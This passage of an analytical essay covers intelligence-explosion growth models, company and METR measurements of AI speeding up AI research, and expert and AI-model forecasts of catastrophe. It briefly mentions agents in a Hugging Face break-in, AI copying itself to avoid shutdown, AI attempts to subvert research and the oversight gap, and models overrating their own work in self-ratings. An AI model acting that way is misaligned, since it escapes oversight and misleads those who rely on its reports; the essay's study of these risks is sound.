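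Even that would not show whether the process was safe. Ord notes that if AI made progress ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, it would bring many of the same dangers as an explosion.

### What exactly is growing

The shape of a growth curve depends on how people measure capability, as with Elo ratings in chess. Taking the logarithm of a double exponential gives an ordinary exponential. A singularity is more robust, because when a quantity goes to infinity in finite time, its logarithm does too.

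Some measures can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. Suppose an AI system fails at 1 task in 100, and its failure rate falls steadily to zero over ten years. The average number of tasks between failures is 100 at the start, 200 after five years, 1,000 after nine, 10,000 after 9.9 and infinite after ten. Over the same period, the system's reliability rises only from 99 to 100 percent. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where the first equations had a singularity that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

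METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the number of tasks between failures. If it became infinite, AI systems would do the kinds of task in METR's tests with perfect reliability, but they might still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extrapolates this measure to forecast when AI will automate coding, and assumes that it should eventually reach infinity. That is reasonable for predicting when AI will match people on tasks like METR's, but an infinite time horizon would not imply unlimited intelligence.

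### What a short record can show

Ord's most important result for forecasters is that measuring returns over a limited stretch cannot confirm or rule out a singularity unless the forecaster also assumes a particular form for the growth law. Whether there is a singularity depends on the whole curve out to infinity, and people can observe only the beginning of it.

If s in the standard model is 0.9 until A reaches 1,000 and 1.2 from then on, with k at 0.7, progress looks like a fizzle for the first 14 years, and capability becomes infinite 14 years later. If s is instead 1.2 until A reaches 1,000 and exactly 1 afterwards, anyone who measured the first five years would predict a singularity. It would never come, although capability would keep growing sixteenfold every year.

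Ord still counts measured returns above 1 as evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as evidence against. He also wants forecasters to consider whether returns are rising or falling and how far generation times could shrink. But tiny differences determine the outcome when the true values are near a threshold, and the available measurements are rough. Tadepalli's efficiency estimate of 1.07 is near a threshold, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

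A model doesn't have to be right about infinite growth to support the warning from Chan and colleagues, which was only of years of progress compressed into months. It might be accurate for that long even if it fails later. But the extrapolation is still very long if progress has to accelerate by itself. In the standard model, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A<sup>s−1</sup>, so for growth to become ten times faster, A has to rise 100,000-fold if s is 1.2 and ten-billionfold if s is 1.1. The models give firmer support to a large one-time jump when AI takes over the research, and companies can begin to measure the size of that jump before it is complete.

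### What the percentages depend on

The 60 percent from Davidson and Houlden and the 49 percent from Tadepalli are both conditional on their equations. A forecaster who wants an overall probability also has to decide how likely each set of equations is to be right. Suppose the forecaster accepts a 60 percent chance of an explosion if AI labour can replace experiments, and no chance if it can't. The overall chance is 30 percent if the two cases are equally likely, and 54 percent if the odds are nine to one in favour of the first. Whitfill and Wu's data don't provide those odds.

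None of these models estimates the chance of catastrophe if an explosion happens, because they have no term for what AI systems would aim at or whether people could correct them. The earlier example, with invented numbers, gave a 20 percent chance of an explosion and a 10 percent chance that an explosion would kill everyone. If better data moved the estimated returns from 0.9 to 1.9, the first number would have to rise, but the second would still be a guess. A growth model can estimate how many months people would have to respond, but converting those months into a chance of survival takes the same kind of judgement Carlsmith used for his fifth step.

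## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does. These figures are difficult to convert into an estimate of the pace of progress, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind appeared to give very different estimates.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, proposes tracking how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

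The rater has to decide how much each piece of work counts and at what point AI is leading the work rather than helping with it. A constant bias in these judgments could not produce such a steep rise, but it could make the 26 percent figure much too high or too low.

Counting code takes less judgement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code in May 2026. According to an Anthropic securities filing that the news site Infobae reported in October, the share was over 90 percent in September, and each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

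Writing code is only part of research, however. *When AI builds itself* describes how employees progress from carrying out tasks others have specified, to working out how to reach a goal, to deciding which problems are worth working on. Claude has also improved at research judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choices held up against the human researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

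### Why a large share can bring a small speed-up

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days of the work ten times faster but doesn't help with the other ten. The 90 days shrink to nine, so the project takes 19 days and goes about 5.3 times faster overall. The ten days of work that AI didn't help with now take up more than half of the project, up from a tenth. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

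| Share of the original work that AI speeds up | Whole project if AI is ten times faster | Whole project if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times faster | 1.35 times faster |
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 90% | 5.3 times faster | 10 times faster |
| 99% | 9.2 times faster | 100 times faster |

If Claude did its 26 percent of Anthropic's work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To make it twice as fast, people would also have to do the remaining 74 percent about one and a half times as fast, which is possible because they use AI for that work too. According to The Next Web, human review of code already limits how fast Anthropic can go.

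The table holds the amount of useful work fixed, but AI also makes it easy to do things that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. If a team finishes 100 tasks a month and AI adds 35 unimportant ones, AI has done 26 percent of the 135 tasks, but the team's research is no faster. A blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives this as a reason for guessing that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code. A 45-fold rise in code could therefore come with only a very modest rise in the pace of research.

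### Asking researchers and timing them

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is an unreliable alternative, because people are bad at judging this. In a 2025 trial, METR let experienced software developers use AI on a random selection of their tasks. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models do speed developers up.

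METR can no longer measure well how much AI speeds up developers, partly because the tools have improved. Developers who expect a lot of help from AI don't want to do tasks without it, so METR's trial misses the people and tasks that would benefit most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some developers from taking part. In an update on the trial, METR (2026) concluded that the speed-up it measured was probably a lower bound.

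Doing a task faster does not always add proportionate value, either. A researcher who makes twenty charts in the time two used to take is ten times faster at making charts, but gains little if two were enough. For this reason, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey published in May. That month METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey. METR considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

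Even a reliable figure for staff productivity would not show how much faster overall progress had become. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate and guesses that making staff five times faster would be enough. If progress rises as a fixed power of staff speed, a fourfold gain makes progress 1.8 times faster on the post's guess but only 1.3 times faster on Anthropic's estimate, which would be easy to mistake for no change.

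### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A better method is to measure how fast the models improve rather than rely on staff. METR used this method to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

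METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

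Some of the acceleration might have causes other than AI doing research. If AI caused 80 percent of it, as METR guessed, and the overall pace doubled, the pace would have risen to 1.2 times its earlier level without AI. AI therefore made progress about 1.7 times faster than it would otherwise have been. If the overall pace rose to only 1.4 times its earlier level, AI made progress about 1.3 times faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

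A change in how companies build models could also explain a faster trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of capability. The apparent cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models brought a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, during METR's baseline period, so they are a poor explanation for a further acceleration after October 2025.

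Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the key evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers. Even Anthropic's researchers saw several plausible interpretations of much of that evidence.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed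 a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's estimate is the strongest evidence so far for people who expect an intelligence explosion. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But a single doubling is also consistent with Naam's view, since even a weak feedback loop could produce one.

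### Google DeepMind's two accounts

A month before METR's study came out, Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. AI had automated parts of the work, but people were still involved. The news site Decrypt reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The Argon model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

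The 88 percent is compatible with Anthropic's figure for code because Google DeepMind counts how often a person takes part, while Anthropic counts how much of the code Claude writes. If AI wrote 90 percent of every change at a company and a person guided almost all of the changes, both figures would be high. AI also wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code.

On 29 November, the Financial Times published an interview with Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Google had released four of them in about five weeks. He meant that AI systems help researchers design models, tune their settings, generate training data and fix faults, and he did not claim that the process runs by itself.

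These two accounts can both be true. If the next improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, and AI lets the company do 1.5 times as much work in the same time, AI is a major factor but the pace stays the same, when without AI it would have fallen by a third. The loop may also have become stronger since October, but four releases in five weeks don't establish that, because a company can make several versions of a model, with different trade-offs between speed and depth, from much the same research. The October report is better evidence about pace because it compares the company's progress with an earlier trend, and it supports the sceptics' view, though only for one company.

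### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The benchmark scores behind METR's estimate come mostly from tasks with clear answers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, which are closer to ordinary research. It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

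OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on real work and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. A doubling in the growth of a similar index might therefore correspond to a much smaller, or larger, change in how useful models are to researchers.

On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. These are weaknesses in judgement, the skill that matters most in the AI Futures Project's simulation, and they fit the view that people will remain a bottleneck for some time. But Epoch studies AI and doesn't build it, and writing a good report on data centres is a different job from finding a better training method, which a company can test by running it.

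The models also favored their own output over better human work. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's 26 percent figure, since models produced that rating. A model that favors its own work could easily also overstate how much of that work it led, though these are different biases.

### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, before most of these figures existed, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The questions covered whether and how AI would automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what the risks and remedies were.

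Seventeen participants described a similar path, from AI that helps with programming to AI that makes discoveries by itself. All but two of the participants, 23 people, were willing to talk about an intelligence explosion as if it followed naturally from automating AI research, which is weaker than predicting one. They disagreed widely about when and how fast it would happen. The study also defined an explosion as self-sustaining exponential growth, which is often too slow to meet Thorstad's definition. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

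Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The group is not a fair sample of the field. The interviewers invited 182 people, many of whom they found by searching for work on recursive self-improvement or through an AI safety training programme, and heard mainly from those who wanted to discuss it. Researchers at AI companies know the work best, but they also chose careers that make more sense if AI will be very powerful.

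One participant, a professor, predicted that once AI could carry out whole cycles of research, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would do everything they could to remove people from the process. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could do AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and four expected a public release. Twelve participants mentioned companies' wish to stay ahead of competitors, and ten mentioned the shortage of computing power, which a company might prefer to use for its own research. If companies do keep such models internal, anyone who judges the pace of AI research from released models will notice an acceleration late.

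### Measurements that would separate the views

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that nearly all the evidence comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics to improve this evidence. The table lists six of them, with the main difficulty of each.

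| What to measure | What it could show | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still add anything | Skilled participants are expensive and vary in ability |
| How researchers spend their time | What AI has taken over, and how much checking people do | Privacy |
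| Computing power as a share of research spending | Whether companies are replacing staff with machines | Other things also change spending |
| AI attempts to subvert real research | How much oversight the work needs | Companies can count only the attempts they notice |
| Computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | How fast software is improving | The figure doesn't reveal the cause |

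Several of these metrics concern what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. Faster AI researchers produce more work for people to check, and companies may employ fewer people to check it. The paper recommends reading metrics together, since AI involvement in major decisions would be much more worrying if undetected errors were also increasing. It also suggests that companies report some figures to governments in confidence, which would get around the secrecy that weakened METR's study.

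Most of the metrics can't settle the disagreement between people who expect an explosion and those who expect a slowdown, because both groups expect AI to do more and more of the work. They disagree about what happens after the first speed-up. If METR repeated its study in a year and found Anthropic's models improving at four times the old pace, the feedback loop would look strong. If the pace was still double, AI would only be making up for the growing difficulty of the work. But METR's margin of error is so wide that it would be hard to distinguish a doubling of the old pace from a 2.5-fold increase, and a faster pace could also result from Anthropic hiring more people or buying more chips.

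A trial could remove those other causes. A company could form two teams with the same number of equally skilled researchers and the same computing power, and give one team its newest model and the other a model from a year earlier. After six months it would compare how far each team had cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance. The team with the older model might have cut it by half, for example, and the team with the newer model by two-thirds. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would show whether the newer model's advantage grew or shrank.

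This would test Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that smarter systems are proportionately better at designing their successors. *What Improves, Who Drives It* explains that AI systems can keep getting better while the method of improving them stays the same, so better systems are not by themselves evidence of a greater ability to produce further improvements. Growing advantages would support the case for an explosion, while shrinking ones would support Thorstad's and Naam's doubts about it.

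The trial would be hard to run, because the company would have to keep its best model from some of its own researchers for months, and METR's developers were reluctant to give up AI even for single tasks. It would also cover only a few generations, too few, as Ord showed, to confirm or rule out a singularity. But for governments deciding how much time they have, knowing whether the next speed-up will be larger or smaller than the last would be far more useful than another figure for the share of code that AI writes.

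## Whether forecasters' probabilities carry information

The probability of a catastrophe has to come from judgement, because growth models and company measurements can't supply it. Since 2022, researchers have collected estimates from AI experts, superforecasters and, most recently, AI models. They range from a small fraction of 1 percent to almost 100 percent, partly because people disagree and partly because they are estimating the chance of different events.

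### Figures from individuals

Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent caused an uproar in September 2026, but others in the field give much higher figures. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. Irving used to be chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, so he has seen more evidence than most. He says his figure reflects several basic disputes about AI safety that are still open, and he doesn't claim it is precise. He doesn't expect anyone to settle these disputes until it is too late to change course. His 50 percent is therefore a little like the 50 percent for Alexander's biased coin, where nobody knew which way the bias went.

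In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) collects several more estimates of the probability of doom. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99 percent and Elon Musk at around 20 percent. Yann LeCun, a founder of modern machine learning, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton recently said 10 to 20 percent, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

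Scribner notes that some people use "doom" for extinction and others for the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Reports of an estimate can also change the event it refers to. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance of a "catastrophic outcome". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives his estimate as a 25 percent chance of human extinction within the next few decades. If Amodei's "catastrophic outcome" includes a future in which people survive but lose control, his figure for extinction must be lower.

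News reports can mistake a probability for a share of experts. In a survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, experts gave roughly a 20 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths, within five years. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) instead reported in its headline that one in five scientists think AI could develop such capabilities. A million deaths is also very different from extinction, since about one person in 8,000 would die.

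### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to avoid these confusions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It gave 169 people, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 of them experts on various risks, the same precisely worded questions. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. "Extinction" meant a world population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians for disasters caused by AI:

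| Event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed mainly about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and less about whether one would cause human extinction. Dividing each group's probability of extinction by its probability of catastrophe gives 18 percent for the superforecasters and 25 percent for the experts, so both thought that most AI catastrophes would stop well short of killing everyone. One reason participants gave is that millions of people live in remote places, and an AI would have little to gain from hunting them down.

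Selection may explain some of that disagreement. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes extinction risk very seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The wording of a question can matter even more. When the organisers asked members of the public about extinction, the median answer was 5 percent with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another. People who have never thought about a question will still give a number, which may depend mostly on the wording.

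For the later dates, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. The people who did this best were also less worried. Among the top fifth, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent for superforecasters and 0.24 percent for AI experts, although only five experts were in that group. This favours the low figures only if people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting the future. Superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters' answers, and the two groups were equally good at predicting the experts' answers. A simpler explanation for the superforecasters' success is that they are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years.

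The groups had similar priorities despite the gap in their probabilities. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both gave AI the largest share.

### Why the two sides disagreed

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 experts who worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out what explained the gap. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

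Almost none of the forecasters changed their estimates much. The worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain their disagreement. Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive can't explain it either. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the worried group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas of thought.

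They disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group expected AI to go far beyond human ability sooner, to develop dangerous goals more often, and to be able to kill everyone more easily. It also had less faith in society's response. When the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time, and the worried group gave a 40 percent chance.

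These differences reflected different habits of reasoning. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted real demonstrations. One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. But the institute calculated that learning the answer would close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, on average.

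The break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of demonstration the sceptics had in mind, though people caught the agents involved. A sceptic who is no more worried now than in 2023 should be able to explain why.

Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. That may be sensible, since peers notice things a forecaster has missed. But it also means that 11 people with similar opinions provide much less evidence than they would if they had reached those opinions separately.

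### The expert panel in 2026

The institute now surveys a larger group every few months through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. The panel's *Wave 2* (2025) report covers 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people from industry and staff at policy think tanks, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), so they made these judgements more quickly than the ones from 2023 were made.

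The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate for a future in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a future in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. The table shows the experts' medians.

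| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 or 2100, and about twelve times as likely by 2030. Panellists explained that faster progress leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of the population.

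The 5 percent for 2100 is less than half of the 12 percent that 30 AI experts gave for the same event in the 2022 tournament. The panel behind the 5 percent includes many economists and policy researchers, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts gave this a 62 percent chance, superforecasters 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Superforecasters therefore expected serious accidents at least as much as the experts did, and their doubts in 2022 were about accidents on the scale of extinction.

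This forecast has the advantage of being checkable. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it ever happens, will happen by 2031. The overall chance of it happening by then is roughly 16 percent according to the experts and 18 percent according to the superforecasters. These figures are too close for the outcome to show which group was better.

### AI models as forecasters

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began asking AI models the same kind of question for its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Every week, each of four models searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources, and the institute publishes the median. At launch, the models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

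On 10 September, the models' median probability that AI would kill at least 10 percent of humanity was 0.01 percent within a year, 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison, the models' probabilities were a little higher than its human experts' for 2030 and two to three times as high for 2050 and 2100. The models' probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 19 percent, so AI accounted for about two-thirds of it.

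For 2050, individual models ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra). If the median of the four is 6 percent, the middle two average 6 percent, and since neither is above 7.5, neither can be below 4.5. Three models therefore roughly agreed, and Opus 5 was the exception. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the four models come from only two companies, share much of their training text, and can find the same published forecasts online. Their figures also change from week to week, which may be why Harford reported less than 5 percent for 2050.

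The models forecast ordinary questions very well. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters had probably drawn level with skilled humans on ForecastBench, its test of predictions about real events. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition. He works with a company that makes such agents, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. The economist Tyler Cowen, who expected parity to take one or two years, was much closer than the forecaster Nate Silver, who expected it to take 10 to 15; the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports both predictions.

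### The figures side by side

| Who | When | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Irving | October 2026 | Everyone dies because of AI | None given | About 50% |
| Hinton | August 2026 | "Doom" | None given | 10–20% |
| Amodei | 2025 or earlier | "Catastrophic outcome" | None given | 10–25% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% |
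| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Worried group | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models | September 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2100 | 12.3% |

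Hubinger's figure and the AI models' figure are similar in size but cover different outcomes and periods. If the models' risk rises evenly between 2030 and 2050, their forecasts imply about a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe within Hubinger's ten years. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament rated extinction about a fifth as likely as catastrophe. Applying that ratio to the models' forecasts gives roughly a 0.4 percent chance of extinction within the ten years, so Hubinger's estimate is about 25 times theirs.

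By the same ratio, the models' 12.3 percent by 2100 corresponds to an extinction risk of 2 to 3 percent. That is near the AI experts' answer in 2022 and much higher than the superforecasters'.

### How earlier forecasts about AI turned out

Nobody can yet grade these forecasts of catastrophe, but forecasters have made other predictions about AI whose outcomes are now known. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, with 35 points out of 42.

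An event with a 2.3 percent chance happens about one time in 43, so a single surprise could be bad luck. But Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did so in September. If the two events were unrelated, the chance of both would be about 1 in 870. They are related, because anyone who underestimates AI at mathematics will probably get both wrong, but even so, bad luck is no longer a convincing explanation.

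Forecasts were also wrong outside mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were also too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Epoch AI separately scored predictions about 2025 by 421 people, mostly early in their careers. The table gives results from both analyses.

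| Who made the forecast | What they forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers | When AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | 2026 |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Todd | Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
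| Epoch AI's 421 people | Score on FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Epoch AI's 421 people | Score on a software engineering test, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Epoch AI's 421 people | Score on a cybersecurity test, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Epoch AI's 421 people | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Epoch AI's 421 people | Americans who call technology the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |

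People who followed AI closely enough to answer a survey about it predicted benchmark results well, but were less accurate about AI's effects in the wider world. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that AI able to do every job would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Their accuracy on benchmarks is a reason to take their forecasts of AI capabilities seriously. But those who expected such AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later, so a year of results could not show whose view of the next decade was better.

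The median forecaster in the survey gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. OpenAI did raise it, after its models became able to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. One question doesn't show that the forecasts were poor, but the result suggests that forecasters can underestimate risks as well as test scores.

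Company leaders erred in the other direction. Of five prominent predictions that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026, four gave dates that were too early, including Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025. Anthropic reported reaching that share of its own code in September 2026. Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will take six months, people should expect it to take six to 18 months. The Ledger collects the most prominent predictions, so its score of one in five is not a fair measure of how often company leaders are right.

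Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Superforecasters have also adjusted their forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do.

### What underestimating progress implies about catastrophe

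If superforecasters now expect powerful AI sooner, their estimate of extinction risk should rise, but perhaps not by much. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent. Even with that assumption, the superforecasters' median was below the experts' original 2 percent.

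The 2023 project supports the same conclusion, since its two groups agreed about powerful AI by 2100 but differed more than a hundredfold on the probability of catastrophe. Most of their dispute is about what powerful AI would do and how people would respond, which olympiad medals and revenue figures don't test.

A forecaster can be wrong about AI progress and still be right about the risk. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance, and catastrophe a 10 percent chance if progress is rapid and no chance otherwise. Their overall probability of catastrophe is 2 percent. Now suppose rapid progress was in fact certain. If the chance of catastrophe under rapid progress was really 2 percent, the forecaster's two errors cancelled out and the overall figure was correct. If that chance was really 30 percent, the overall figure was too low by a factor of 15. We can't determine from the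 record on AI progress which case is closer to the truth.

### Whether skill carries over

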